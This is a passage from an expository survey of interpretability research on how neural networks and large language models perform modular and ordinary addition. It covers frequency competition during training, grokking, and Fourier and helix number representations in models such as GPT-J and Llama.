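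The squared cosine in front does not cancel. When every frequency has equal weight, it creates two false peaks, at the candidates 2a and 2b, each about half as high as the peak at the right answer. For 5 + 9 modulo 23, the right answer, 14, still scores highest at 10.5, while candidates 10 and 18 each score 4.75 and all the others score −1, up to a common scale factor.

He et al. tested this arrangement by building 128-neuron networks with waves of a fixed size. The loss was 1.64 with one frequency, averaged 0.029 with four, and was 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ with all 11. Restricting the phases to the range from 0° to 72° raised the loss to 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 of uniform guessing.

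The formulas above assume squaring, whereas the trained network used ReLU. Replacing ReLU with x² or |x| after training left accuracy at 100%, while replacing it with x or x³ reduced accuracy to about 4%, the level of chance. The network thus depends on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike. Squaring also treats them alike, so the formulas are a reasonable guide to the ReLU network.

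### Two frequencies competing in one neuron

At the start of training a neuron's weights are random and contain every frequency. He and colleagues derived equations for how these change while the weights are still very small. For one frequency in one neuron, let α be the size of its wave in the input weights, β its size in the output weights, and D = 2φ − ψ its misalignment. Then

$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}\approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}\approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D,$$
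$$\frac{dD}{dt}\approx -p\left(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D.$$

The paper's main text has a minus sign inside the last bracket. The plus sign given here comes from the appendix and agrees with the separate equations for the two phases.

Each of these equations involves only one frequency in one neuron. According to the third, the misalignment D shrinks towards zero, and shrinks faster when the waves are larger. According to the first two, the waves grow fastest when D is zero. Alignment and growth therefore reinforce each other. If D starts above 90°, the waves shrink at first while their phases turn towards each other.

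Suppose frequencies A and B start at the same size in both layers, with A misaligned by 30° and B by 90°. The table gives the output size β, calculated from the equations, as a multiple of its starting value β₀. Time is in units of 1/(pβ₀).

| Time | Size of A | Misalignment of A | Size of B | Misalignment of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 30° | 1 | 90° |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 9.5° | 1.1 | 39° |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | 1.5° | 1.5 | 10° |
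| 0.5 | 3.7 | 0.3° | 2.1 | 3.7° |
| 0.6 | 14 | under 0.1° | 3.3 | 0.8° |

By time 0.5 both frequencies are almost aligned, but A aligned earlier and so has had longer to grow. Each grows at a rate roughly proportional to the square of its size, so A's lead then widens quickly. In the equations, A becomes infinite at about 0.635 and B at about 0.753. In a real network the growth slows before then, because the equations hold only while the network gives all the answers nearly equal probability.

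A frequency can also win despite poor alignment if it starts large enough. If B had started 20% larger in both layers, it would have gone through the same stages 20% faster and become infinite at time 0.627, just before A.

He and his co-authors call this the lottery ticket mechanism, because each frequency's chance of winning depends on its random starting values. Their proof covers only frequencies that start at the same size, and it shows that the best aligned one wins with high probability. Their simulations also included different starting sizes. Different neurons have different winners, which explains why a wide network ends up with every frequency.

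The proofs assume squaring neurons, very small starting weights and training on all pairs. Squaring neurons often train badly in practice, because a few well-aligned ones grow much faster than the rest and dominate the output. ReLU avoids this, but it adds waves at multiples of a neuron's main frequency. For example, the input weights of a neuron with frequency 1 also acquire small waves of frequencies 3 and 5. In the analysis, the strength of these added waves falls with the square of the multiple.

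### The same process with some pairs missing

To study grokking, He and colleagues trained the network on 75% of the pairs with a weight decay of 2. They divided the run into three stages, according to whether weight decay or loss minimization had more influence.

In the first stage, the network fits its training pairs and its weights grow quickly. It first learns the pairs that appear in both orders, such as 5 + 9 and 9 + 5, and gets the others wrong. Once it has memorised all the training pairs, test accuracy reaches about 70%, because the network treats both orders of a pair identically and so gets a test pair right if its reverse was in the training set. It fails on every other test pair. One frequency is already becoming dominant in each neuron, but other frequencies remain sizeable because some pairs are missing from the training data.

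In the second stage, both influences are strong. The dominant frequencies keep growing while weight decay removes the weaker ones, and test loss falls sharply. From about step 10,000, the training loss is so small that weight decay becomes the stronger influence. The weights then shrink, and test accuracy slowly approaches 100%.

In this account, memorisation and the final algorithm have a common origin, because the competition between frequencies begins while the network is still memorising. This part of the work describes experiments, because the theorems assume a complete training set. The total size of the weights also grew during the second stage, whereas in Nanda's main network it fell while the clock algorithm was forming. Whether the total is rising or falling therefore does not reliably indicate which stage a network is in.

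### Deriving the waves from the data

In October 2026, Yunji Wang and colleagues objected in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that this analysis breaks the weights into waves from the outset, and so assumes that waves are the right way to describe modular addition. Researchers knew this only from looking inside trained networks. Wang and colleagues set out to derive the waves from the training data.

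They start with a table of probabilities, which they call a probability signature. For a fixed a, it lists the probability of each combination of b and the answer. With p = 7 and a = 2, the combinations (0, 2), (1, 3) and so on through (6, 1) each have probability 1/7, and all others have probability 0. Multiplying a list of seven numbers by this table shifts the list by two places and divides each number by 7.

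When the weights are small, these tables determine the main part of each update. If u, v and w are a neuron's weights for a, b and the answer, the update to u for a = x is approximately proportional to

$$\frac1p\sum_b v_b\,w_{b+x},$$

minus a term that is the same for every x. This measures how well v matches w after a shift of x places. The tables for all values of a are shifts, so the lists that a shift only multiplies by a constant simplify all of them at once. As shown earlier, those lists are waves. Rewriting the updates in terms of waves separates them into one group of equations per frequency, much like those of He and colleagues.

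The earlier equations still hold despite this objection. Any list of p numbers can be written as a sum of waves, so writing the weights this way assumes nothing about what the network will learn. The new derivation adds a reason to choose waves that doesn't depend on already knowing the answer, and a procedure for finding the equivalent of waves in other tasks.

Wang and colleagues tried the procedure on XOR, which compares two binary numbers digit by digit and returns 1 wherever they differ. For 64 numbers, it predicts weights resembling the Hadamard basis, a set of lists of +1s and −1s, and trained networks did develop neurons with such weights. However, XOR is a group operation, and the same lists come from its irreducible representations, so the theory of Chughtai and colleagues also predicts them. A non-group operation would be a more informative test.

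They also tested the simplified equations on addition modulo 7 with 50 neurons, starting the equations and a real network from the same weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations correctly predicted it for 93% of those neurons. Guessing would be right about a third of the time, since there are only three frequencies.

The signatures also explain why, when some training examples have random answers, the loss on those examples falls faster at first than the loss on correct ones. In a correct addition table, two pairs with the same value of *a* never have the same answer. When answers are random, two such pairs sometimes have the same one, and an update for one pair then also helps the other. This prediction doesn't involve sinusoids, so it provides some independent support for the approach.

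In this account, weight decay shrinks most neurons towards zero, and only those with a frequency that grows fast enough survive. In experiments with modulus 113 and 10% random labels, networks trained without weight decay memorised all the training data and did not generalise. With moderate weight decay they generalised and ignored the random labels, and with too much they did not learn at all. The derivation applies only while the weights are small, and Wang and his co-authors do not claim that it describes all of training.

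### Grokking without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) report in *Emergence in non-neural models* that a non-neural method also groks modular arithmetic and learns comparable structure. As He and colleagues note, the method does not use backpropagation, the procedure that computes how each weight in a layered network affects the loss.

The method relies on the average gradient outer product,

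$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^T,$$

where f is the current predictor and x₁ to x_n are the training inputs. The gradient ∇f(x) measures how the prediction responds to a small change in each part of the input. G therefore records which combinations of inputs the predictor is most sensitive to, and a learning method can use it to give those combinations more weight.

This result shows that grokking doesn't require competition between frequencies inside a neuron or alignment of phases between layers, since this method has no neurons. Neural networks may still arrive at their sinusoids through these processes. The method and the networks share the task, including its shift symmetry, and a way of learning which features of the input matter. An explanation based on those two things is more likely to cover both cases, although Wang and colleagues derived their version for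 a neural network.

### From two-layer networks to transformers

The theoretical results in this section apply to networks with one hidden layer, also called two-layer networks because they have two layers of weights.

| Source | Result | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Gromov | explicit weights that add correctly | squaring neurons, enough of them to cancel unwanted waves |
| Morwani and colleagues | the largest margin requires single-frequency neurons and every frequency | squaring neurons, all pairs in the training set, L₂,₃ norm |
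| Li and colleagues | the same for sums of k numbers | neurons that take the kth power, L₂,ₖ₊₁ norm |
| He and colleagues | phases align, and the best-aligned frequency wins | squaring neurons, all pairs, small starting weights of equal size |
| Wang and colleagues | early updates separate by frequency | smooth activation function, small starting weights |

None of these explanations covers attention. Li and colleagues also trained one-layer transformers and found that each dimension of the product of W_K and W_Q contained two cosine waves of different frequencies, but their theorem does not predict this.

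The number of frequencies is a larger discrepancy. The margin theorem requires all 56 for p = 113, but Nanda's main network used five, and in general the number grows only logarithmically with the modulus. The lottery ticket mechanism does not explain this either. If the frequencies of the 433 single-frequency neurons in Nanda's network had been independent, they would almost certainly have covered all 56. Neurons in a transformer share a learned embedding, so they are not independent in the way the theory assumes.

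The embedding may favour a small number of frequencies. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs, doubling all the weights multiplies both the logits and the sum of squared weights by 4. One frequency at strength 3 then has the same penalty under ordinary weight decay as three frequencies at strength 1, and using all the frequencies gives a larger margin. A learned embedding adds a third layer of weights, so doubling everything multiplies the logits by 8 but the sum of squares still by only 4. One frequency at strength 3 now has about 2.1 times the penalty of one at strength 1, while three separate frequencies at strength 1 have 3 times the penalty. Weight decay would then favour a few strong frequencies. This rough calculation would fit the finding by McCracken and colleagues that adding an embedding or a second hidden layer reduces the number of frequencies to a handful,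 but none of these theorems establishes this effect for a trained transformer.

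## Looking for the same features in large language models

Sinusoids suit modular addition because its answers wrap around at p, whereas sums in ordinary addition keep growing as the inputs grow. Researchers have nevertheless found sinusoids in how large language models represent numbers, mostly with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A sinusoid's period is the number of steps it takes to repeat, so a sinusoid of frequency k over p numbers has period p/k. A sinusoid of period 10 has the same value at 5, 15 and 95, which makes it useful for last digits. Researchers disagree about what the models do with these sinusoids, even for a sum as simple as 36 + 59.

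### How the search differs

A language model processes text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or numbers. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, has a single token for each number from 0 to 361, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has one for each number up to 999. Larger numbers take several tokens. Google's Gemma 2 9B uses a separate token for each digit, so it also has to combine them.

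A large language model uses the same weights for addition and for other tasks, so if deleting a component ruins the model's sums, that component may have been needed to read the question. An analyst can test all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, but not every sentence that might contain them. The wording also affects the answers. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) got much better answers when they added an instruction such as "Output ONLY a number" to the sum.

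Researchers therefore rely heavily on activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another. For example, they run the model on 36 + 59 and save the vector at the token "36" in some layer. They then run it on 12 + 59, swap in the saved vector and check whether the answer moves from 71 towards 95. They can also swap in a formula's approximation of the vector to test whether the formula captures the information the model uses.

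### What a wave in the embeddings proves

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) applied the discrete Fourier transform to the number embeddings of GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with about 1.5 billion parameters. The periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out, and other pre-trained models had similar patterns. A wave of period 2.5 makes two cycles in five steps, so it also carries information about remainders after division by 5.

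Two years later, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every pre-trained model they examined, including the newer GPT-OSS, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. They also found these peaks in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. People presumably write round numbers more often than others, which would give the counts a period of 10.

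A peak in the Fourier spectrum of a model's number embeddings is weak evidence that the model can use the wave at that period. Suppose a model represents each number below 1,000 by a single value, its last digit plus its number of whole tens, so that 47 becomes 7 + 4 = 11. Over all 1,000 numbers, the wave of period 10 has about 100 times the power of its neighbours in the spectrum. But 38 and 56 also become 11, so the rest of the model cannot recover the last digit from this value. Fu and colleagues prove that a linear classifier can recover remainders modulo T only if the embeddings have some power at period T or its harmonics. They also prove that no amount of power guarantees that it can.

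The study trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text. It then used linear probes, classifiers that predict a property from weighted sums of a model's internal values, to identify the last digit of numbers. The probe was right for about 87% of numbers in a transformer but did no better than guessing in an LSTM, an older recurrent architecture, even though the LSTM's embeddings had more power at period 10.

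The peaks and the probe's accuracy also come from different features of the text. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, preserving only how often each number appeared overall, the transformer still developed the peaks, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. The probe did better when the model had access to the words and other numbers near each number.

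They criticise both Nanda's team and Zhou and colleagues for inferring modular structure from a spectrum. The warning is fair, but both teams also found that accuracy fell when they removed waves, which is much stronger evidence than a spectrum.

Most large pre-trained models pass the probe test. Fu and colleagues could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that sinusoidal probes can also read numbers from the internal activations of six models when the numbers occur in ordinary sentences. Probes show only that the information is present, so an intervention is needed to find out whether the model uses it.

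### Slow waves for size, fast waves for remainders

Zhou and colleagues ran such interventions on GPT-2-XL after fine-tuning it, or training it further, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74% of unseen questions correctly.

"Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition" converted the output of each layer directly into logits. Some layers gave higher logits to all the numbers near the right answer, while others gave higher logits to all the numbers with the same remainder as the answer after division by some number, for instance every even number when the answer was even. Across the candidate numbers, the first kind of output contains waves with long periods, and the second contains waves with short periods.

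To test whether the model needed both kinds of wave, the researchers split them at a period of about 10.4 and removed one kind at a time. The table shows the accuracy after each removal.

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (low frequency) | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| Fast (high frequency) | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

The MLP layers thus supply most of the information about the size of the answer. Without their slow waves, the model typically missed by 10, 50 or 100 but got the last digit right. For 36 + 59, it might answer 85 or 105 instead of 95. Without the fast waves in attention, most errors were smaller than 6.

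The roles of the attention and MLP layers are less distinct for remainders. Removing the fast waves from the MLP layers lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points, but by about 51 points if they have already been removed from the attention layers. The MLP layers can evidently compute remainders too, which matters most when the attention layers cannot.

Zhou and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning, giving them four worked examples in the prompt. Phi-2 and GPT-J had similar waves in their layer outputs. The researchers could examine only the mistakes of closed models, and every wrong answer from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was off by a multiple of 10. This is consistent with the use of waves, but a model that added digit by digit and made a mistake in the tens column would produce the same errors.

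### Why models trained only on addition can miss the fast waves

Pre-training made a large difference. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL on addition from random weights, it reached only 94.44% accuracy, had no prominent fast waves and often missed by one. GPT-2-small reached 53.95%, but when they gave it pre-trained number embeddings and kept these fixed, it reached 100% from all five random starts. The small model's low accuracy without these embeddings was evidently due mostly to a poor representation of the numbers.

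Fu and colleagues found that the result depends on how the model divides numbers into tokens. Their tokens hold up to three digits, so a nine-digit number takes three tokens. Computing the last token of a sum is addition modulo 1,000. For example, 700 + 600 gives 300, with 1 to carry. The other tokens work the same way, except that they may also receive a carry of 1. Adding long numbers therefore includes the modular addition that the small networks were trained on. Transformers trained from scratch on numbers of up to nine digits learned clear waves, and probes could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

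If each number and each sum fits into one token, the task has no wrap-around. With sums up to 999, the same type of transformer learned different sinusoidal features depending on the optimiser and the random initialisation, and the probes stayed near chance. The 2024 models also used one token per number, so their failure does not show that high-frequency features require pre-training on text.

The periods also depend on the number base. Probes could read remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 from networks trained on six-digit sums in base 15. In base 16 the probes did no better than chance, which Fu and colleagues attribute to the fact that 16 is not a product of smaller coprime numbers. This can't be the whole explanation, since small networks learn usable sinusoidal features modulo 113, which is prime.

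### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark went further than the earlier work by proposing how a model combines the two numbers it adds. They studied sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 in three models, without fine-tuning. GPT-J answered 80.5% of the sums correctly, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama 3.1 8B 98.0%.

A helix is a curve that goes round in a circle while also moving forwards, like a coiled spring. They fitted the vector for a number a with a generalised helix, which has one straight line and several circles:

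$$h(a)\approx C\,\Big[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\Big]^T,$$

where C is a matrix fitted separately for each layer. The list has nine entries, although the sine of period 2 is zero at every whole number and contributes nothing.

Activation patching tested whether this formula was good enough for the model to use. For each version of the vector for *a*, the table gives the largest increase in the right answer's logit after swapping it in at any layer of GPT-J.

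| What replaces the vector for a | Increase in the right answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The actual vector | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the straight line | 6.83 |
| First nine principal components | 6.13 |
| Ninth-degree polynomial | 3.09 |

The helix recovered about 86% of the full effect, more than the principal components did. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no effect, so the result is not just due to the formula being flexible enough to fit anything. But the principal components did better than the helix on multiplication by 1.5, division by 5 with the remainder dropped, and a simple equation, so the model's representation of numbers must contain more than the helix.

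### The clock account of 36 + 59

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a + b, and MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this a version of the clock algorithm.

| Period | Angle for 36 | Angle for 59 | Angle for the sum | What this fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
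| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | last digit 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | last two digits 95 |

The circle of period 100 alone would distinguish 95 from every other number below 100, but only by a narrow margin, since neighbouring numbers are 3.6° apart. Suppose the model scores each candidate by a cosine at each of the four periods, with equal weight. The right answer, 95, then scores 4 and its neighbour 94 scores only 1.12. The highest-scoring wrong answers within 50 of 95 are 85 and 105, which score 3.81 because they match 95 on the three circles with shorter periods. Further away, 5 and 185 also score 3.81, and 195 scores 4, the same as 95, so only the straight line can rule it out.

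This calculation fits GPT-J's mistakes. Of its wrong numerical answers, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether failed carries were the cause, but answers that were 10 too low were no more common in sums that needed a carry. They attribute the errors to the last stage, where the logits have a strong period-10 component and a general slope in favour of smaller numbers.

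Longer sums seem to produce a different kind of error. According to a summary in *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, Wen and others found that mistakes in ten-digit sums tend to be off by one. They attribute these mistakes to noise in an internal carry signal.

The circles may also make the model less sensitive to noise in its representation of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line very closely to GPT-J's number vectors, but adding along this line gave the right answer for less than 20% of sums below 100, whereas GPT-J got more than 80% right.

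### How much the clock account explains

In the most detailed test, Kantamneni and Tegmark kept 4,587 of GPT-J's neurons, about 1% of the total, and replaced the rest with their average values. The model could still complete 80% of the prompts. They then replaced the inputs of the kept neurons with formulas made of a straight line and waves in a, b and a + b, which gave roughly 75% of the performance of the real inputs. If both figures apply to the same neurons, the formulas would be enough for the model to complete about 60% of the prompts. In Nanda's small network, similar replacements had left accuracy unchanged.

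Kantamneni and Tegmark found helices for a and b going into the middle layers and a helix for a + b coming out, but they also could not isolate the central step, the multiplication that the trigonometric identities require. Without evidence of this step, their results fit the pizza algorithm as well as the clock algorithm, because both end with waves in a + b. They acknowledge that the clock may be only one of several methods these models use.

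The account is also weaker for Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of the three models. Its vectors for the individual numbers fitted the helix, but the helix for a + b had less effect on the answer than in the other models. The paper suggests that Llama's gated MLP layers, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums together, may let it add in another way.

### A large set of separate rules

A few months earlier, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reported a different result in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that each important neuron implements its own simple rule, which they call a heuristic, and that the models use no single algorithm for arithmetic. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B activates when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180,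 and raises the logits of the numbers in that range.

They used patching to find the 200 most important neurons in each of the model's 16 later layers. For each neuron, they compared the sums that activated it most with the sums that fit a given rule. If the overlap was above 60%, they assigned the neuron to that rule. By this standard, 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule.

On this account, a model can compute 36 + 59 = 95 without any single neuron encoding that fact. Some neurons may respond to sums between 80 and 100, others to odd sums or sums ending in 5, and still others to an even first number. Each raises the logit of 95 a little, and together they make it the highest.

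Two experiments tested the rules. In the first, switching off all the neurons of one rule lowered accuracy on the sums to which it applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered accuracy on other sums by less. In the second, Nikankin and colleagues switched off neurons from the rules that should apply to each sum, which lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons from other rules. They could therefore use the numbers in a sum to predict which neurons the model needed to solve it.

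The sums the model got wrong had slightly more applicable neurons on average than those it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail where too few rules applied. On the sums it got wrong, these neurons boosted the correct answer slightly less. The account is better at explaining which neurons matter than at explaining which sums the model gets wrong.

### An estimate and a last digit

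In 2025, Anthropic reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds along two parallel paths, one for the approximate size of the answer and one for its last digit. The researchers broke the model's activity down into features, each of which responds to a recognisable pattern, and traced which ones contributed to a particular answer.

A reader's review of the study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes a feature that activates for inputs ending in 6 and 9 and promotes outputs ending in 5. For 36 + 59, this leaves candidates such as 85, 95 and 105. The other path's estimate then only has to be within 5 of the right answer to single out 95. The review compares such features to entries in a lookup table.

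This evidence comes from tracing individual prompts, so it gives little indication of how often the model adds this way. The researchers describe their graph for a medical question in the same study as a partial account of the mechanisms. For other tasks, they report that they often had to change features far beyond their normal activity to affect the model's answer.

### Where the accounts conflict

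| Account | Main model | How the model gets from 36 + 59 to 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | GPT-2-XL, fine-tuned | slow waves favour numbers around 95, and fast waves favour odd numbers and numbers ending in 5 |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J | adds the angles of 36 and 59 on four circles |
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | many neurons with separate rules each add a little to the logit of 95 |
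| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | one path estimates the size while another matches 6 and 9 with 5 |

In all of these accounts, the model combines partial information about the answer, including some about its last digit. The accounts differ on how the model gets that digit. Adding angles is a single rule that covers every pair of last digits, while a lookup table needs a separate entry for each pair, 100 in total, or 55 if the order doesn't matter.

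The activity of a single neuron is often not enough to decide between the two explanations. If it follows a wave of period 10 in a + b, the neuron may be most active for sums ending in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would classify the neuron as a rule for that last digit, whereas Kantamneni and Tegmark would count it as part of the clock. Both teams examined GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so they don't disagree because they studied different models. Nikankin and colleagues accept that waves play a part but call them "only a partial view", since other neurons respond to ranges of numbers.

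The better test is whether neurons with the same period add angles together. If they do, their combined output should point to the right position on the circle for every pair of inputs. A set of unrelated rules would miss some pairs and cover others more than once. The first detailed test of this kind in a large model used questions about the calendar.

### Weekdays and months

Answering "What month is six months after August?" amounts to addition modulo 12, so it is closer to the small networks' task than 36 + 59 is. Joshua Engels and colleagues found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year on circles. A model could answer the question by rotating its representation of August halfway around the circle of months.

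Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B starts with ordinary addition rather than adding modulo 12 directly. To find the month six months after August, the eighth month, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February in later layers. For intervals of up to one full cycle, it correctly answered 82% of such questions about months, 92% about weekdays and 97% about hours. Most errors occurred when the answer passed the end of the cycle.

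Feucht and colleagues found a circle at the word for the month or day throughout the model. But the model combines its two inputs at the last token in layer 18, before a circle for the answer reliably appears there in layers 22 to 25.

Patching gave stronger evidence. Copying the relevant part of the model's state from "6+8=" into a question about months usually made the model answer "February". Copying in the opposite direction, from "six months after August" into an ordinary sum, made it answer 14, or sometimes 114. Across all the questions about months, copying in this second direction produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never produced a month.

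The model often gives the wrong answer to questions such as "twenty months after October". In the same experiment, Feucht and colleagues copied the model's state from such failed questions into an ordinary sum, and it gave the correct total, here 30, in 63% of cases. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the result into a month. The model also could not do explicit modular arithmetic with moduli 7, 12 and 24, even though it could answer most of the equivalent questions about calendars and clocks.

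### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Llama's intermediate sums contain waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, even for questions about months. Feucht and colleagues traced these waves to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's neurons. Switching off these 28 lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in the layer lowered it only to 86%.

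The 28 neurons form separate groups, one for each period. Each neuron pushes the model's state in a fixed direction on its group's circle, by an amount that depends on the inputs. When the model computes four hours after 18:00, the pushes in each plotted group add up to an arrow pointing to 22 on the circle. This is much closer to adding angles than to applying unrelated rules.

Some of these neurons, however, look like heuristics when examined individually. One neuron multiplies two inputs. For questions about hours, the first input responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5. The neuron's role in the rotation is visible only when it is examined together with the other neurons of period 5. The clock account and the heuristics account therefore seem to describe the same neurons in this layer of Llama at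 different levels of detail.

The multiplication inside each neuron may also supply the step that was missing in GPT-J. When the question is about a calendar or clock, about 17 of the 28 neurons multiply one factor that depends on the starting point by another that depends on the interval. The formula for the cosine of a sum requires products of this kind. In ordinary addition, both factors depend on both numbers, so this explanation does not directly apply.

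The model needs fast waves, such as those of period 2, to distinguish a month from its neighbours. When Feucht and colleagues switched off only the two neurons of period 2, probability moved from the right month to the months next to it.

To change the model's answer by setting the waves directly, they had to make the waves ten times stronger than normal, so these waves alone may not fully control the later layers. The 28 neurons also do worse when both numbers are large, probably because the selection missed some neurons with long periods. They did not examine how the model turns 14 into February, and they intervened on only one model, from 2024. Fu and colleagues studied how newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 represent numbers, but did not trace how the models add them.

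### Delayed generalisation during pre-training

Grokking is harder to define for a language model than for a small network that sees the same training pairs thousands of times. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that most language models see each piece of text only about once, and that researchers test them on tasks other than predicting the next token. The usual comparison of training and test accuracy therefore doesn't work, and researchers have to define the training and test examples in some other way.

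*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) divides test sentences according to whether their critical phrase has already appeared word for word in the training text. It tests models of 35, 60 and 130 million parameters throughout early pre-training on five grammatical phenomena from BLiMP, a benchmark that pairs each grammatical sentence with an ungrammatical one. The models consistently reached high accuracy on sentences with familiar phrases before they did on the others.

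This resembles the delay in small networks, but there is another possible explanation. Phrases that occur in the training text are probably more common, which may make them easier to judge. The study compares its results with random splits into groups of the same sizes, which rules out an effect of group size but not of difficulty.

Studies of pre-training have found that arithmetic develops gradually, without a late jump. Nikankin and colleagues examined copies of Pythia-6.9B saved between steps 23,000 and 143,000. The neurons that follow rules in the finished model appeared gradually, and those already present accounted for an average of 79% of the rules' contribution at each stage. Switching off the relevant neurons reduced accuracy in every copy, so they found no sign that the model had replaced an earlier method. Fu and colleagues also saw both the waves and the readable remainders develop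 smoothly as their transformer learned from text.

A transformer of the same size did show a late jump when trained on addition alone, with about 500,000 different sums each repeated roughly 1,000 times. With AdamW, the network grokked from one of two random starts and never generalised from the other.

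## Judging which findings carry over to large models

The claim that the modular addition results carry over to language models could mean that these models contain sinusoids, that they add by rotating angles, that they generalise long after memorising, or that the same tools work on them. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. For example, there is good evidence that language models use sinusoids to represent numbers, but the studies that followed arithmetic ability through pre-training found that it develops gradually, without a late jump.

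### How to check a claim of transfer

An analyst can check such a claim in four steps:

1. State whether it concerns a feature, an algorithm, a training behaviour or a method of analysis.
2. List the conditions that produced the result in the small network.
3. Find out which of them hold in the larger model.
4. Where a condition fails, look for direct evidence from the larger model, or narrow the claim.

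Kantamneni and Tegmark's evidence supports the claim that GPT-J builds waves in a + b and uses them to choose its answer, but it does not establish that GPT-J adds with the clock algorithm. The formulas they fitted recovered only part of GPT-J's performance on sums, and they could not isolate the multiplication that the algorithm needs. In Nanda's main network, by contrast, the hidden neurons' combined output followed the cosine and sine of a + b, and replacing most of the neurons with formulas left accuracy unchanged. Nanda and his colleagues could establish this because they could run every input and because the network did nothing except add, whereas GPT-J does much else.

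A finding from a small model can still hold in large models when a condition for expecting it to carry over isn't met. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around as modular addition does, so the small network gave little reason to expect sinusoids in language models. Researchers found them anyway, and altering or removing them changed the models' answers. The evidence for the claim now comes from those experiments, though the small network suggested what to look for.

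### Seven conditions of the small task

The table applies the third step to the conditions that made modular addition easy to study.

| Condition in the small task | Does it hold in a large language model? | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| One exact rule gives the right answer | Yes for sums and calendar questions, no for most text | Knowing what the network should compute |
| Analysts can run all 12,769 inputs | Only for narrow sets, such as sums of two numbers below 100 | Claims about every input |
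| Analysts know a suitable mathematical basis | Partly for numbers and dates, rarely for anything else | Fourier analysis, restricted and excluded loss |
| One circuit dominates | No, because the same weights serve many tasks | Reading an ablation as evidence about one task |
| Training makes thousands of passes over little data | Rarely in pre-training, sometimes in fine-tuning | Grokking in its original form |
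| Weight decay is strong | It is usually weaker, and the training loss stays well above zero | The cleanup phase |
| An expert can spend weeks on one algorithm | Not for every behaviour of the model | A complete explanation |

A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ three-token prompts, which would take about 32 years to run at a million per second. The analyst has to test a sample instead. If an explanation holds on 10,000 random prompts without exception, the analyst can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 prompts of that kind. The explanation could still fail about 300,000 times in a billion such prompts, and the sample gives no information about other kinds of prompt.

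The right basis is easy to miss even in a small network. In a network trained on modular multiplication, the few key frequencies stand out only after the analyst relabels the numbers. Nobody knows the equivalent relabelling for most of what a language model does, such as following an argument or recognising sarcasm. An analyst who finds no structure in such cases cannot tell whether the model has none or the analyst used the wrong basis.

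The training conditions differ just as much. Language models see most text only about once, and their weight decay is usually weaker. With a typical learning rate of 0.0003 and weight decay of 0.1, the decay multiplies every weight by 0.99997 at each update. An unused weight therefore takes about 23,000 steps to halve, compared with 700 in the small network. Over a long run, this is still enough to shrink unused weights.

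The more important difference is probably the training loss. In the small network, weight decay became the stronger influence once the loss was close to zero. A language model that is continually trained on new text doesn't reach such a low loss. Fine-tuning it for many passes over a small set of examples can recreate these conditions, so grokking of the original kind is more likely then than during pre-training.

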